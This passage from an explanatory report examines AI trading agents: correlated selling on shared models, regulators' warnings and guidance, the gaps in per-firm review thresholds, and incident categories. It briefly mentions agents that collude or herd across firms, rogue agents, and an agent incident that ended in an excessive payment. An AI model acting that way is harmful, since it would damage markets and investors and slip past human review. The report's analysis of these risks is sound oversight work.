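independent equivalents = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

If ten forecasters are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones, the correlation between them is about 0.68. At that correlation, even a thousand forecasters would be equivalent to fewer than 1.5 independent ones. The forecasters were not trading shares, so the figure is only a rough guide to how similarly trading agents would behave.

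AI agents that never copy one another can still all sell at once if they use the same model and read the same headline. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, for instance, a false headline was enough to make hundreds of agents sell within minutes. Ren and colleagues report that in experiments at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, AI agents herded (copied other traders) less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. These results do not rule out correlated decisions, because they measure only copying.

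Nobody has measured the size of the effect in live markets. Economists could use the Lakonishok–Shleifer–Vishny measure, which estimates how much more investors trade in the same direction than they would by chance, but none of the studies that Ren and colleagues reviewed had applied it to live trading by agents.

#### Warnings from the Bank of England and Congress

In April, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability told a parliamentary committee that the evidence did not suggest financial firms were using advanced AI in a way that posed a systemic risk (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). Breeden added that the risks were likely to increase, potentially rapidly. The Bank is working with authorities abroad on simulations to learn when trading agents might herd and make a market crisis worse. The work could also explore whether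 changing the agents' objectives would help.

In June, Breeden gave a stronger warning in a speech in Portugal, saying that agents could cause a "market meltdown" if they all reacted to a signal in the same way, according to The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026). The same month, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC chair 13 questions about correlated decisions and herding by AI agents at registered brokers, Wang and Saxena report.

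#### Why one firm's escalation rules miss the pattern

Suppose 200 firms each own 30,000 shares in the same company and send any order above 50,000 shares to a human reviewer. A misleading headline leads all their agents to sell within five minutes. Together they sell 6 million shares, which could exceed the stock's normal daily volume, but no order reaches a reviewer.

Each firm's log shows one order of normal size with a plausible reason. A reviewer would see a falling price and might conclude that the agent was right to sell. Lowering the threshold to 20,000 shares would send the orders to 200 reviewers, but none would know about the other 199 orders.

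A firm can protect itself without knowing who else is selling. It can freeze its agents' orders when the price falls unusually fast, or require a second news source before a large sale. It can also check whether several of its own agents depend on the same model or data.

Identifying the common cause requires records from many firms. An exchange can see that sales have surged, but not which orders came from the same model. Supervisors could trace the surge to a shared model or data source if firms recorded the model, version and main data sources behind each order in a common format. These records would be most useful after an incident, because collecting and comparing them would probably take far longer than five minutes.

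### Are the existing rules enough?

Many regulators prefer rules that apply whatever technology a firm uses. ESMA applies the EU's algorithmic trading rules to AI and expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. Britain's principles for managing model risk cover any model that informs a bank's business decisions, and Breeden defended this approach in April. Its clear advantage is that a firm cannot escape its duties by calling its software an agent.

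In a June speech, Breeden accepted that the approach has limits. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* quotes Breeden as saying that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". Breeden also thought it unrealistic to rely on a person to oversee every action. The two positions are compatible if firms keep the same duties but need new methods to meet them. For example, a firm could still have a duty to test an algorithm but run fifty replays instead of one.

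#### US guidance that leaves agents out

US banking regulators, by contrast, left generative and agentic AI out of their April 2026 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2 and issued jointly with two other agencies, replaced guidance from 2011. The exclusion appears in a footnote, which describes both kinds of AI as new and rapidly evolving. At a large bank, the guidance would cover the statistical model that estimates volatility, but not an agent that decides whether to trade on the estimate.

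The exclusion matters less than it might seem. Under the same footnote, banks should still choose suitable controls for systems outside the guidance. SR 26-2 is not mandatory even for the models it covers, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices. Some of its principles also suit agents well, such as the advice to consider the combined risk of models that share assumptions, data or methods. A bank could apply this advice to its own agents, but it would not see those of other firms.

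US regulators have since moved towards covering agents. In the autumn, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, issued a framework for its examiners that mainly concerns generative and agentic AI. The framework includes banks' market activities and uses the government's new term for AI, "Super Intelligence". A bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, and examiners are not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. On this view, a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

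State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions and risk tiers for examining banks' AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The same month, Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that attorneys general wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies that had left AI agents out of their guidance.

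These practices do little to help individual investors. Finder reviewed the terms of five retail platforms that offer AI trading agents and found that all five leave the investment risk with the customer. Robinhood states that it does not control, supervise or audit the agents that customers connect. Customers can disconnect an agent, but they are unlikely to keep the ten kinds of record or run fifty replays.

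#### New categories for incidents

Some researchers have designed categories of failure specifically for AI agents, such as the twelve failure modes described earlier. For trading agents, Ren and colleagues use five types of risk as classes of failure:

- Model risk: an agent's apparent skill comes from errors in its testing.
- Strategy risk: the agent follows its rules but takes unsound positions.
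- Operational and cyber risk: an outage, attack or corrupted memory disrupts its decisions.
- Conduct and compliance risk: the firm cannot show why the agent traded or that it had permission.
- Systemic and market-integrity risk: agents at several firms herd, collude or fail together.

The last two types cover problems that could easily be absent from a log of losses and outages. But a single label would still leave out much of what happened in the token transfer, which began with a software crash, then involved a missing balance and ended with an excessive payment. A firm could keep the five separate fields described earlier and add "agent's memory" and "supplier's model" as possible places of origin. Staff could then still compare new incidents with older ones, which would be harder with an entirely new classification. The firm should also record the model version so that staff can find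 other incidents involving the same one.

#### Traders who expect a long wait

St. Clair (2026) reported in November, in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, that professional traders doubt AI agents will replace them soon, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders have an interest in keeping their jobs, but their view fits the British survey's finding that few firms gave AI agents much autonomy.

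Relationships matter most when traders negotiate large or unusual deals, and less for small hedging orders on an exchange, which software already handles. Retail customers have also begun to use agents without waiting for institutions to do so.

Even if the traders are right, firms cannot wait until agents trade unsupervised to change their records and tests. At firms that already feed AI signals into conventional order software, a supplier's model update can change the trades even if the firm's own code stays the same.
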